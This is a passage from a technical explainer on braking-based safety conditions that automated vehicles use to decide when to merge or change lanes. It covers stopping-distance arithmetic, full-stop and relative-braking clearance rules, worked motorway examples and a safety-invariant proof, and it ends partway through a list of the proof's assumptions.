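# Braking-based safety conditions for merging and lane changes by automated vehicles

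## The decision to enter a gap and the braking arithmetic it needs

An automated vehicle that merges or changes lanes enters a gap between vehicles that have priority over it. Its software must first judge whether the gap is safe to enter. Braking-based safety conditions are rules for making that judgement by comparing the distances between the vehicles with the distances they would need to brake. If there isn't enough room, the vehicle waits.

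Researchers build such rules into driving software, regulators write them into vehicle regulations, and testers use them to work out which situations a vehicle should be able to handle. The rules use the school formula for braking distance, but people differ in what they assume about how fast other drivers might be going, how quickly they react, and how hard it is fair to make them brake. At motorway speed, those assumptions can change the required gap by many tens of metres.

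### One lane change

Suppose an automated vehicle is behind a slow truck on a motorway and might change lanes. Engineers call the vehicle making this decision the ego vehicle. Only two vehicles in the next lane affect the decision. The front vehicle will be directly ahead of the ego vehicle after the lane change, and the arriving vehicle is approaching from behind, usually at a higher speed. Vehicles farther ahead or behind can be ignored because one of these two is between them and the ego vehicle.

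The arriving vehicle has the right of way, and its driver does not have to make a gap for the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle alone must therefore check that the gap is safe to enter.

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide a lane change into two phases. In the caution phase, the ego vehicle waits or approaches while remaining able to stop before the conflict. In the progress phase, it changes lanes. The vehicle may switch from caution to progress only when the clearance condition holds. The same division works for joining a main road at a yield sign and for crossing an intersection.

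In their lane change, the ego vehicle follows the truck during the caution phase, far enough back that it could stop before reaching the truck's current position. On every software cycle (at least five times a second in their numerical example), it also checks the clearance condition for the next lane. Once the condition holds, it turns on its indicator, takes the front vehicle as its new leader and moves sideways while following it. Neither the truck nor any vehicle behind the ego vehicle in the old lane may be changing lanes at that moment, and the ego vehicle relies on their indicators to tell whether they are.

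In this design, the software runs the check only during the caution phase and does not repeat it when the ego vehicle is halfway over the lane marking. A gap that passes must therefore leave enough room for whatever the other two vehicles may plausibly do during the rest of the move, which pushes designers towards large margins.

### The cost of too much caution

If the margins are so large that the clearance condition never holds, the ego vehicle never changes lane. This rules out lane-change collisions, but Bozga and Sifakis treat it as a defect. In one of their examples, the scene above, a vehicle stays behind a truck although it has the power to overtake and the outside lane is free. In another, a vehicle stops at a yield sign when the main road is empty. They warn that such behaviour wastes road space and can end in deadlock.

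The fault resembles what roboticists call the Freezing Robot Problem, in which a robot in a shared space makes little or no progress because its safety rules are too cautious. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) adds that if a robot always stops for an obstacle, people nearby soon learn that they can step in front of it whenever they like, and it then freezes more often.

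Requiring a longer gap makes a vehicle wait longer, and the effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour pass along a lane at 30 m/s (108 km/h), so that they are 108 m apart on average. If they arrive at random, which is a simplification because real traffic bunches, a little over a third of the gaps are longer than 108 m, about one in seven is longer than 216 m, and one in twenty is longer than 324 m. Each extra 108 m required removes nearly two thirds of the gaps that were still usable, so adding a safety margin can easily lengthen the wait from seconds to minutes.

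Some real driving software gets stuck in this way. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open autopilots, and three of them (Autoware, MILE and Transfuser) failed to move in the lane-change tests however much room they had. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) looked more closely at Transfuser, which handles the whole driving task with a single AI model. At 4 m/s, Transfuser stayed in its lane even where a safe lane change was possible. It could not change lanes when a stationary vehicle was less than 45 m ahead in its own lane, although it needs only 1.9 m to stop from that speed.

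All three autopilots would pass a test that counted only collisions. Li and colleagues argue that, in testing generally, a vehicle can satisfy almost any safety requirement by not moving forward, so a tester who ignores performance may miss a real failure.

Cautious driving doesn't reliably prevent collisions, either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware in 120 runs of merging into a roundabout with circulating traffic, and eight ended in collisions. One of its measures was the smallest time to collision, meaning the time left before impact if both vehicles continued as they were. By that measure, 103 of the 112 runs without a collision were conservative or ultra-conservative, and none were assertive or aggressive. A vehicle can be cautious nearly all the time and still merge at the wrong moment, and a larger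 margin doesn't help a vehicle that misjudges when that margin is available.

### How far a vehicle travels while it stops

Every condition in this family draws on the stopping distance B(v), the distance a vehicle needs to brake from speed v to a standstill. The usual formula assumes that the vehicle brakes at a constant rate b, so that its speed falls by the same amount every second. It then comes to rest after v/b seconds. Because the speed falls evenly from v to zero, the average speed on the way is v/2. Distance is average speed multiplied by time:

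B(v) = (v/2) × (v/b) = v²/(2b)

With v in metres per second and b in metres per second squared, the stopping distance is in metres. It grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. At a braking rate of 3.4 m/s², a stop from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) takes about 28 m, and a stop from 100 km/h takes about 113 m.

The figure of 3.4 m/s² comes from road design. According to the Federal Highway Administration's summary *Elements of Design*, US highway engineers adopted it (as 11.2 ft/s²) in place of an older calculation based on friction. The Texas transport department's *Stopping Sight Distance* gives the reasoning: about 90 percent of drivers brake harder than this when they have to, and braking at this rate leaves them in control of the steering on a wet road. AASHTO, the association of US state highway officials, calls the rate comfortable for most drivers, in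 a passage that Engineers Edge reproduces. Bozga and Sifakis use the same value in their numerical examples.

According to FHWA's *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, most vehicles can brake at 0.7 g or better in an emergency stop. That is about twice the design rate of 3.4 m/s² and would cut the 113 m to about 56 m. A stopping distance calculated at the design rate therefore describes a firm, controlled stop that leaves some braking in reserve.

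The formula assumes a constant braking rate, but real vehicles take time to reach their full rate. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, calculated the stopping distances of Apollo, an open-source autopilot, from the braking profile in its software. Apollo may brake at up to 6 m/s², but it has to build up to that rate gradually and then ease off again. From 20 m/s it needs 50 m to stop, less than the 59 m the formula gives at 3.4 m/s². From 5 m/s it needs 6.1 m, more than the 3.7 m the formula gives at the same rate. The formula is good enough for comparing clearance conditions, but a vehicle that acts on the result needs its own braking curve.

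Then there is the response time, the delay between an event and the moment a vehicle begins to brake because of it. During a response time ρ the vehicle carries on at speed v and covers a distance vρ, so the whole distance from the event to the standstill is

vρ + v²/(2b)

Road designers in Texas assume that a human driver takes 2.5 seconds to start braking. This is cautious, since Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, report a mean of 1.3 seconds and a 90th percentile of 2.2 seconds from a large study that recorded ordinary drivers in crashes and near-crashes. With a 2.5-second delay, a driver at 50 km/h travels 35 m before the brakes come on and needs roughly 63 m in all to stop. At 100 km/h, the driver travels 69 m before braking and needs roughly 180 m in all.

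The distance covered during the reaction time grows in proportion to speed and the braking distance with its square, so braking makes up a larger share of the stopping distance at higher speeds. In TxDOT's table, the reaction distance is larger up to 35 mph (56 km/h), and the braking distance is larger from 40 mph upwards. At 70 mph (113 km/h), braking takes 143 m and reaction 78 m. Most of the stopping distance on a motorway is therefore braking distance, so the required clearance changes greatly if a condition leaves out one vehicle's braking distance or subtracts it from another's.

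### Three forms of condition

A full-stop condition requires enough room for a complete stop, without counting the distance the vehicle ahead would cover while braking. A relative-braking condition subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle ahead from that room, because a moving vehicle cannot stop instantly. A required-deceleration condition limits how hard the arriving vehicle would have to brake to avoid hitting the ego vehicle.

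All three forms are in use. Bozga and Sifakis rely on full-stop conditions. The relative-braking form is the core of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe distances between vehicles. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) gives the RSS distance along the lane as a function of the two speeds, the response time, a maximum acceleration, and a minimum and a maximum braking rate. *VLM-CASE* (2026) keeps the RSS subtraction but bases the ego vehicle's assumed braking rate on road grip and adds extra distance when the view ahead is poor.

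Required-deceleration conditions appear in regulation. UN Regulation 171, for example, prohibits starting a lane change when the vehicle approaching in the target lane is closer than a critical distance. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) measured cars with lane-change assistance in live traffic and found that some of their lane changes started when the approaching vehicle was closer than this. In one assisted lane change, the driver behind faced a situation that the study's safety model rated as hard.

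### The worked example

We compare the forms using the same values for each. The ego vehicle and the front vehicle both drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the arriving vehicle drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The speed limit is 33.3 m/s (120 km/h), and comfortable braking is 3.4 m/s² for every vehicle.

| | Speed | Time to stop | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle, front vehicle | 25 m/s | 7.4 s | 92 m |
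| Arriving vehicle | 30 m/s | 8.8 s | 132 m |
| A vehicle at the speed limit | 33.3 m/s | 9.8 s | 163 m |

The last row accounts for the possibility that the arriving vehicle may speed up after the ego vehicle decides to enter the gap. A cautious designer replaces the measured speed in the condition with an upper bound V, usually the legal limit. In this example, that adds 31 m to the arriving vehicle's calculated stopping distance, although its measured speed is unchanged.

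The example fixes no response time. Some conditions include one and others leave it out, and that is one of the differences worth seeing.

If all three vehicles hold their speeds, the gap ahead of the ego vehicle stays constant and the gap behind it shrinks by 5 m per second. The arriving vehicle then only has to slow by 5 m/s to avoid a collision. If the ego vehicle has to brake to a standstill just after it has moved over, the arriving vehicle may have to slow by the full 30 m/s. The forms of the safety condition differ in how much of this range they cover. We can compare them by how far back each requires the arriving vehicle to be, and how far ahead the front vehicle, before the ego vehicle may pull out from behind the truck.

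## Conditions that demand room for a full stop

The lane change described above is one case of a general method. In *Safe by Design Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) aim to build safety into an autopilot's design, so that engineers don't have to establish it by testing alone. They start from the principle that traffic rules give each vehicle a stretch of road ahead, and the vehicle is responsible for being able to stop within it. If every vehicle meets this responsibility and no two stretches overlap, no vehicles collide.

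When a vehicle enters a gap, the vehicle arriving behind it must still have room to stop. To check this, the ego vehicle needs the braking distances of vehicles and the duration of its own manoeuvre.

### The braking function and the speed-control function

The first quantity needed is the stopping distance B(v). Bozga and Sifakis allow any function with B(0) = 0 that increases with speed. The constant-braking formula v²/(2b) qualifies, and so can a curve measured on a real vehicle.

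Their example of B accounts for software that gives one braking command per cycle and cannot change it until the next. The last cycle of a stop therefore lasts its full duration even when little speed is left. This adds little to the stopping distance. With a one-second cycle and braking at 3.4 m/s², a stop from 25 m/s takes 92.3 m instead of 91.9 m.

An autopilot that runs on a neural network may have no explicit braking curve. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* gives a way to find one in simulation. The vehicle drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, and the testers repeat the run with the obstacle farther away each time. B(v) is the first distance at which the vehicle stops without hitting the obstacle.

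The second ingredient is the speed-control function C, which chooses the speed for the next cycle. It takes the current speed and a list of the speed limits ahead with their distances. It returns two values, the greatest speed change that respects all the limits and the distance the vehicle will cover during the cycle. A place where the vehicle must stop, such as a stop line, is listed as a speed limit of zero.

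C works only if the vehicle can still slow down in time for every limit on the list. For a limit L at distance d, Bozga and Sifakis write this as

B(v) ≤ d + B(L)

The distance needed to slow from v to L is the stopping distance from v minus the stopping distance from L. If that difference is no more than d, the vehicle can slow to L within d. C must then choose a new speed that satisfies the same inequality from the new position, so that the inequality still holds when the next cycle starts.

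In one of their illustrations, the limit is 100 km/h now, 50 km/h after 40 m, and zero after 140 m, and the vehicle brakes at 3.4 m/s². To meet the 50 km/h limit, it must be able to stop within 68 m, which is the 40 m to the sign plus the 28 m needed to stop from 50 km/h. At 90 km/h it needs 92 m, so it is already too fast. At 60 km/h it needs only 41 m. But if it accelerates from 60 km/h at its full 2.5 m/s² for one second, it covers 18 m and then needs 54 m to stop, a total of 72 m, which exceeds the 68 m. C therefore picks a gentler acceleration of a little under 2 m/s².

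The inequality treats a stop from 20 m/s as braking from 20 to 15 m/s followed by an ordinary stop from 15 m/s, which is not accurate for every vehicle. Li and colleagues checked this for four open autopilots, and it was true only for LGSVL. Apollo stops from 20 m/s in 50 m, and when it passes 15 m/s on the way it has 20.4 m left. If it begins braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 m, because it has to build up its braking force from nothing. A controller that looked up this B in every cycle would calculate, partway through an adequate stop, that it had 11 m too little. So in practice B must have the two properties that Bozga and Sifakis require and also match how C brakes from one cycle to the next.

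### Driving up to a point, and predicting how long it takes

Bozga and Sifakis use B and C in what they call the follow policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing the vehicle's next action. The software chooses a point on the route ahead, which may be a sign or the back of another vehicle. It lists the speed limits on the way, adds a limit of zero at the point, and uses C to set the speed. The vehicle gets as close to the point as it can while always keeping enough room to stop before it.

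When the point is a moving vehicle, the policy uses that vehicle's present position and updates it in the next cycle. At 25 m/s, the ego vehicle therefore stays at least 92 m back, or nearly four seconds of driving.

The follow policy is deterministic, so the software can calculate in advance how long a drive will take. The function tt (for travel time) does this by simulating the drive. It starts from the current speed with the clock at zero, uses C to compute the next speed and distance, adds one cycle to the clock, and repeats until the vehicle has covered the full distance.

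Suppose the ego vehicle is standing 20 m before the point where its road joins the main road. It accelerates at 2.5 m/s², the road beyond is clear, and the steps are one second long:

| Time | Speed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.5 m/s | 1.25 m |
| 2 s | 5.0 m/s | 5.0 m |
| 3 s | 7.5 m/s | 11.25 m |
| 4 s | 10.0 m/s | 20.0 m |

The predicted time is four seconds. If another vehicle were stopped just past the merging point, C would limit the ego vehicle's speed so that it could stop behind that vehicle, and the predicted time would be longer.

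tt tends to overestimate the ego vehicle's arrival time because it counts only whole cycles and assumes the vehicle ahead stays at its present position. If that vehicle moves forward, the ego vehicle arrives at the predicted time or earlier.

### Joining a main road

In the caution phase at a yield sign, the ego vehicle follows the sign as if it were a stopped vehicle, so it can always stop there. In the progress phase, it follows the front vehicle on the main road.

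For the clearance condition, let d be the arriving vehicle's distance from the merging point, and V the speed limit on its road. The ego vehicle needs tt seconds to reach the merging point. In that time the arriving vehicle can cover at most V·tt, which leaves d − V·tt between it and the merging point. At speed V it needs B(V) to stop, so the remaining distance must be at least B(V):

V·tt + B(V) ≤ d

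If no vehicle is in sight on the main road, the software assumes one at the limit of its view, driving at V.

If the vehicle that needed four seconds merges from a standstill onto a main road with a limit of 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), the arriving vehicle may cover 89 m before the ego vehicle reaches the merging point. The arriving vehicle then needs 73 m to stop, so it must be at least 162 m away. If the ego vehicle instead approaches the sign at 5 m/s, it can wait until 3.7 m before the sign to commit. It then reaches the merging point in about 2.8 seconds, and 135 m is enough. A vehicle that stops at every yield sign therefore needs longer gaps than one that approaches slowly and keeps looking, which is a good reason to run the check during the approach as well as at the sign.

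The condition doesn't include the front vehicle. It doesn't need to at a yield sign, because the front vehicle is beyond the merging point, which is beyond the sign. An ego vehicle that can stop at the sign can also stop behind anything farther along its route, so it can switch to following the front vehicle at any moment.

The program uses a true-or-false flag to record whether the condition has held, and a flag set in one cycle takes effect only in the next. In a cycle of 0.2 seconds, a vehicle at 22.2 m/s comes 4.4 m closer. The inequality doesn't include this distance, so an engineer who uses it for a vehicle waiting at the sign should add it.

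### Changing lanes

In a lane change there is no sign to wait at and no fixed merging point. Bozga and Sifakis allow the move to begin when three requirements hold:

1. The arriving vehicle can stop behind the ego vehicle's present position. With d_a as the distance between them, B(V) ≤ d_a.
2. The ego vehicle can stop behind the front vehicle's present position. With v as the ego vehicle's speed and d_f as the distance, B(v) ≤ d_f.
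3. Neither the vehicle ahead nor the vehicle behind in the ego vehicle's own lane is changing lanes.

The second requirement is new compared with the yield sign. Until now the ego vehicle has kept its distance from the truck in its own lane, but that does not determine the gap to the front vehicle in the next lane, which could be 10 m ahead.

The arriving vehicle again counts as driving at the speed limit, while the ego vehicle uses its own measured speed.

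The program is short. In plain notation, it reads:

```
at the start:
    clear = false

in every cycle:
    if not clear:
        follow(vehicle ahead in own lane)
        clear = ( B(V) ≤ d_a  and  B(v) ≤ d_f )
    otherwise:
        follow(front vehicle in the next lane)
```

The last line also covers the indicator and the sideways movement.

The flag tests only the first two requirements, so an engineer who copied the program as printed would omit the third. This would probably endanger a car close behind the ego vehicle that has just begun to pull out and overtake. While that car is still mostly in the old lane, the software may not count it as the arriving vehicle, which could be another car at a distance d_a of 200 m. Both tested requirements would then hold, and the ego vehicle would steer into the path of a car a few metres behind it. Adding a term for the third requirement would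 fix the flag, but that term relies on drivers using their indicators and cameras detecting them.

The vehicle ahead in the old lane can also be a hazard, because the ego vehicle stops following it once the flag is true. This is harmless at 25 m/s, since the ego vehicle starts at least 92 m behind the truck and covers 75 m in a three-second lane change, so it would not reach the truck even if the truck were parked. Li and colleagues assume in their tests that a lane change takes 13.5 m of forward travel, but at 5 m/s the stopping distance is only 3.7 m. The ego vehicle could therefore be 4 m behind a parked car, with both distances in the next lane large enough, and have no room to steer round it. With those figures the problem appears below about 35 km/h. Bozga and Sifakis do say that the sideways movement must be safe, but neither inequality includes this requirement.

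The first requirement guarantees that the arriving vehicle can stop if it reacts to the ego vehicle from the moment of the decision. Its driver might instead take no notice until the ego vehicle has finished moving over. At 33.3 m/s against 25 m/s, the gap shrinks by 8.3 m every second, so after a three-second lane change it is 25 m shorter and B(V) no longer fits into it. The arriving driver could still avoid a collision by slowing to 25 m/s, but could not count on stopping in time if the ego vehicle came to a dead halt. Bozga and Sifakis describe their requirements as the guarantees the ego vehicle needs to "(begin to) drive safely" between the lanes, and "begin" is accurate because the first guarantee may not last through the lane change.

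### The same switch at crossings

Crossings use the same program with different tests. The ego vehicle first follows the sign or light, then sets its flag, then follows the front vehicle beyond the junction. The protected length is the part of its route that the sign or light controls, roughly the width of the junction.

| Junction | The ego vehicle goes when |
|---|---|
| Yield sign | V·tt + B(V) ≤ d, with tt counted to the far end of the protected length |
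| Traffic light | The light is green. The ego vehicle can reach it within the yellow phase, and can leave the junction within the yellow phase plus the time when all lights are red. No other vehicle is in the junction, except one standing still at its own entry. |
| All-way stop | The ego vehicle has stopped at the sign, the junction is clear, and every other waiting vehicle stopped later. |

Only the condition for a yield sign uses the arriving vehicle's braking distance. At a traffic light, the other drivers have a red light, so the condition uses timing instead. At an all-way stop, they are standing still, so it uses order of arrival.

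The traffic-light condition resolves the dilemma of a driver who sees yellow when it is too late to stop and too early to get across. In their tests, Li and colleagues use a yellow phase of 3 seconds, followed by 2 seconds when all lights are red, and a protected length of 24 m. At a steady 15 m/s, an ego vehicle can reach the light before yellow ends from 45 m away, and can leave the junction before the all-red phase ends from 51 m away. It needs 33 m to stop. It therefore commits at 45 m, which is 12 m before the last point at which it could stop. If yellow lasted only 2 seconds, the vehicle could not commit until it was 30 m away, too close to stop from 15 m/s. The follow policy would have slowed it before that point, because the vehicle must be able to stop at the light until the flag is true.

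For the all-way stop, Bozga and Sifakis exclude the case where two vehicles stop at exactly the same time, because each would wait for the other. They suggest breaking ties with a fixed order of priority between the entries.

### The version used for testing

Li and colleagues, who include Sifakis, use conditions of the same kind to test existing autopilots. They need to know which situations a vehicle could have handled safely, so that they can attribute a crash to the autopilot and not to the tester. They calculate the shortest distances at which a safe entry is still possible under the worst assumptions, and start their tests around those values.

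Their calculation needs no step-by-step simulation. It uses two functions of the vehicle's acceleration: AT(v, x) is the time needed to cover distance x while accelerating from speed v, and AV(v, x) is the speed reached at the end. For a merge, where x is the ego vehicle's distance from the merging point, they require

V·AT(v, x) + B(V) ≤ x_a

B(AV(v, x)) ≤ x_f

Here x_a and x_f are the distances of the arriving vehicle and the front vehicle from the merging point. The first line is the merge condition of Bozga and Sifakis with AT in place of tt. The second line is an extra check on the speed at the merging point, needed because the ego vehicle accelerates as hard as it can until it reaches that point and only then reacts to the front vehicle, which may be standing still. Under the follow policy, the ego vehicle instead limits its speed from the start.

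According to its acceleration table, Apollo covers 20 m in 1.8 seconds from a speed of 10 m/s and reaches 12.1 m/s. On a main road with an 80 km/h limit, the arriving vehicle covers 40 m in that time and, with Apollo's brakes, needs another 60 m to stop, so it must be 100 m away. The front vehicle must be about 23 m past the merging point. Using Apollo's speed at the start of the manoeuvre would have given only 17 m, which is too little because Apollo accelerates throughout.

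For a lane change, Li and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle keeps a constant speed v while it covers the distance x to the merging point. The move then takes x/v seconds, and the conditions become

V·(x/v) + B(V) ≤ x_a

B(v) ≤ x_f

The new term V·(x/v) is the distance the arriving vehicle covers during the sideways move, which the simpler condition left out. The arriving driver may therefore keep going at the speed limit until the ego vehicle is in the lane, and brake only then.

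The size of the term depends heavily on the distance x. With the 13.5 m from their tests and a limit of 80 km/h, the term is 60 m at an ego speed of 5 m/s and 15 m at 20 m/s. At 20 m/s, however, a lane change over 13.5 m takes under 0.7 seconds, much less time than drivers normally take. For motorways, the formula should use a longer distance.

At a yield-sign crossing the two versions disagree in the other direction. Li and colleagues require only that the arriving vehicle cannot reach the junction before the ego vehicle has left it, so the term B(V) disappears. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* explains that after a merge the ego vehicle stays in the arriving vehicle's path, so the arriving vehicle may have to stop behind it, whereas after a crossing the path is free again. Starting from rest and accelerating at 2.5 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 4.4 seconds to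 clear a protected length of 24 m. With a speed limit of 80 km/h, the condition of Li and colleagues requires a distance of 97 m, and that of Bozga and Sifakis requires 170 m.

The shorter condition is arithmetically correct, but it allows the arriving vehicle to enter the junction at full speed just as the ego vehicle leaves. If the ego vehicle stalls halfway, 97 m is not enough, since the arriving vehicle may have covered much of that distance before its driver sees anything wrong. The shorter condition is sensible for a tester looking for the limit of what is possible. For a vehicle carrying passengers, requiring the extra 73 m seems better, and Bozga and Sifakis also need it for their proof that vehicles following these rules never collide.

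### What the two versions assume

Both versions assume that the arriving vehicle obeys the speed limit and that the ego vehicle's braking ability is known. Both allow the front vehicle to be stationary. Neither includes a response time for the arriving driver, whose vehicle travels 33 m in one second at 120 km/h. Positions are single points on a route, so vehicle lengths must be added separately.

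The conditions differ most in how the arriving driver is assumed to behave while the ego vehicle moves over. In their lane-change condition, Bozga and Sifakis assume the driver starts making room at once, while Li and colleagues assume the driver continues at the speed limit. Neither assumption describes most drivers well, since they notice an indicator after a moment and slow down a little.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are pessimistic. Entering at the distances they give is safe even in the worst case. Entering at shorter distances may still be safe, for example if the arriving driver slows down early or the ego vehicle accelerates less than it could, but this depends on what the others do.

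Under both versions, if a vehicle may enter when the arriving vehicle is a given distance away, it may also enter when that vehicle is farther away. For example, if entry is allowed at 150 m, it is also allowed at 200 m. Li and colleagues found that most of the eight open autopilots they tested don't behave this consistently.

### The worked example

In the worked example, the condition of Bozga and Sifakis depends on only two of the stopping distances already calculated. The arriving vehicle must be at least B(33.3) = 163 m behind the ego vehicle, and the front vehicle at least B(25) = 92 m ahead.

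In Li and colleagues' version, suppose the lane change takes 3 seconds. The ego vehicle travels 75 m in that time, and an arriving vehicle at the speed limit travels 100 m. The room required behind therefore rises by 100 m, from 163 m to 263 m. This distance is measured from the merging point, which is 75 m ahead of where the ego vehicle makes its decision. At the moment of decision, the arriving vehicle must therefore be 188 m behind the ego vehicle, 25 m more than the original 163 m.

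The other 75 m are part of the required gap in front. The front vehicle must be 92 m beyond the merging point, and therefore 167 m ahead of the ego vehicle when it decides.

| Distance at the moment of decision | Bozga and Sifakis | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving vehicle behind the ego vehicle | 163 m | 188 m |
| Front vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle | 92 m | 167 m |
| Whole gap between the two | 255 m | 355 m |

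In the random traffic assumed in the earlier estimate, about one gap in eleven is at least 255 m long, and about one in twenty-seven is at least 355 m. The second condition would therefore keep the ego vehicle behind its truck much longer.

Most of the difference comes from treating the front vehicle as stationary. In the example it drives at 25 m/s, the same speed as the ego vehicle, so the distance between them would not shrink during the lane change. If Li and colleagues' condition accounted for that movement, 92 m in front at the moment of decision would again be enough, and the whole gap would be 280 m.

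The required distances are much smaller on slower roads. When the speed limit and the ego vehicle's speed are both 50 km/h, the simpler condition requires 28 m on each side.

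## The proof that one passed check keeps the vehicle safe

At a junction, the ego vehicle's software tests the clearance condition before the vehicle moves and doesn't test it again. Bozga and Sifakis prove that, under their assumptions, one passed test is enough. They define a safe state for all the traffic on a map, then show that traffic in a safe state at the start of a software cycle gets through that cycle without a collision and is in a safe state again at the start of the next. The traffic therefore stays safe for any number of cycles and any number of vehicles.

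The definition of a safe state must include room to stop as well as the absence of a crash. Two cars one metre apart at 30 m/s haven't crashed, but they may do so before the software can react. Bozga and Sifakis express the room to stop as free space.

### Free space

A vehicle's free space is the stretch of its route within which it may move and must be able to stop. It begins at the vehicle and ends at the nearest of these points:

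- the obstacle that the vehicle is following, which is the sign or light in the caution phase and the front vehicle in the progress phase
- the point B(V) ahead of the vehicle, where V is the speed limit at its present position
- for each speed-limit sign on the way, the point B(L) beyond that sign, where L is the new limit

On an empty road with a limit of 50 km/h, the free space is only 28 m long, because a vehicle that keeps to the limit never needs more than 28 m to stop. The rest of the road remains available to others.

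When the ego vehicle passes the clearance condition at a yield sign, it stops following the sign and starts following the front vehicle. Its free space, which had ended at the sign, immediately extends across the protected length and onto the main road. The proof has to show that this longer free space doesn't overlap the free space of an arriving vehicle.

*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) describes an earlier design in which a central coordinator prevents the overlaps. The coordinator knows the position of every vehicle and hands out free spaces in each cycle. These spaces must not overlap, and the coordinator may not take back road it has already granted. The later design has no coordinator, and each vehicle works out its own free space from what it can see, so the clearance condition has to prevent the overlaps instead.

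### The two-part invariant

An invariant is a statement that stays true from one step to the next. In this proof it has two parts, and both must hold for every vehicle:

1. The vehicle can stop within its free space, so B(v) is no longer than that space.
2. At a merge or crossing, the vehicle is either still following the sign or light and has not passed it, or it is following something beyond the protected length and the safety condition for that junction holds.

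At a yield sign, the safety condition in the second part is the clearance condition V·tt + B(V) ≤ d. At traffic lights and all-way stops, the safety conditions are the tests given earlier for those junctions.

The software evaluates the condition only before the progress phase, but the invariant requires it to hold in every cycle of that phase. The proof must therefore show that the condition stays true once it is true.

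### Why the condition stays true

In a merge at a yield sign, the arriving vehicle is at distance d from the merging point and the ego vehicle is tt seconds away from that point. Two things change during a cycle of length Δt.

The arriving vehicle covers at most V·Δt, so its new distance d′ is at least d − V·Δt. Meanwhile, the ego vehicle drives the first cycle of the journey that the function tt simulated, so its new predicted time tt′ is at most tt − Δt. It can be shorter if the front vehicle moves on.

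Putting the two together gives

V·tt′ + B(V) ≤ V·tt + B(V) − V·Δt ≤ d − V·Δt ≤ d′

Over one cycle, the required distance falls by at least V·Δt and the available distance falls by at most V·Δt, so if the available distance was sufficient before the cycle, it is still sufficient afterward.

For example, suppose the ego vehicle stands 20 m before the merging point and accelerates at 2.5 m/s², as in the earlier example, so that it needs four seconds. The main road has a limit of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), at which the arriving vehicle needs 28 m to stop. The condition requires 56 + 28 = 84 m. The arriving vehicle is 90 m away and drives at the limit:

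| Time | Predicted time left | Distance required | Distance available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 s | 84 m | 90 m |
| 1 s | 3 s | 70 m | 76 m |
| 2 s | 2 s | 56 m | 62 m |
| 3 s | 1 s | 42 m | 48 m |
| 4 s | 0 s | 28 m | 34 m |

The spare distance of 6 m remains throughout. If the arriving driver had been going at 40 km/h, it would have grown to 17 m.

In the last row, the ego vehicle is at the merging point and the condition reduces to B(V) ≤ d, so the arriving vehicle can still stop before the merging point. From then on, the ego vehicle is the next vehicle ahead of it, and the ordinary rule for following applies.

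The argument depends on the ego vehicle driving as the simulation predicted. If its wheels slip and it takes five seconds to reach the merging point, the arriving vehicle is only 21 m away by then, less than the required 28 m.

The one-cycle delay before the flag takes effect also leaves a small gap in the proof. If the ego vehicle is standing at the sign, the condition can be true when the software tests it and false when the progress phase begins. Bozga and Sifakis assert that it remains true but don't work out this step. Adding V·Δt to the required distance closes the gap. With a 0.2-second cycle, this raises the distance in the example from 84 m to 87 m.

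Slips like this are common enough that some researchers write their proofs in a form a computer can check. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) does this for several variants of the software that drives a vehicle within its lane, and reports that subtle changes in the decision logic created safety-critical edge cases.

### From one cycle to the next

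The remaining steps show that the invariant rules out collisions and that nothing outside the ego vehicle's control can break it.

**Free spaces do not overlap.** On an open road, each vehicle's free space ends at or before the vehicle ahead. At a merge, the ego vehicle's free space extends past the merging point only in the progress phase, when V·tt + B(V) ≤ d, which makes d at least B(V). The arriving vehicle's free space is never longer than B(V), so it ends at or before the merging point. At a traffic light, an overlap would mean that two conflicting directions both had a light other than red. At an all-way stop, it would mean that two vehicles had each stopped before the other.

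**Each vehicle stays inside its free space.** A vehicle that can stop within its free space can always, as a last resort, brake for the next cycle and still stop within the space left. For example, a vehicle at 25 m/s that brakes at 3.4 m/s² for a 0.2-second cycle covers 4.9 m and then needs another 87.0 m to stop. The total of 91.9 m equals its stopping distance at the start of the cycle. Since the vehicles stay inside free spaces that don't overlap, they can't collide during the cycle.

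**Free spaces do not shrink.** The far end of a vehicle's free space never moves back towards it. A new obstacle appearing close ahead could shorten the free space, so Bozga and Sifakis require every change to be "non-intrusive", meaning that either the obstacle ahead has moved forward or the new one is at least B(V) away. An obstacle that far away does not shorten the free space, which never extends beyond B(V). They then show that either the invariant or one of their assumptions excludes each way in which a closer obstacle might appear, such as a vehicle pulling out of a side road.

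Together, these steps prove that traffic that starts in a safe state stays safe. They don't guarantee progress, since traffic that stands still forever is also safe. Bozga and Sifakis prove progress separately for their coordinated design. Their proof requires a cap on the number of vehicles on each loop of road, because a roundabout can fill up until nobody can leave. The result guarantees only that some vehicle is always moving, so a particular vehicle might still wait indefinitely.

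### What the proof assumes

Bozga and Sifakis list four assumptions, which they call mild:

1. **Conflict points are far apart.** Stretches of ordinary road separate merges, crossings and junctions, and a vehicle never sees more than one of them ahead. After leaving one junction, it is therefore always on an open road before it has to deal with the next. A street with side roads every 50 m breaks this assumption for any vehicle that sees 100 m ahead.
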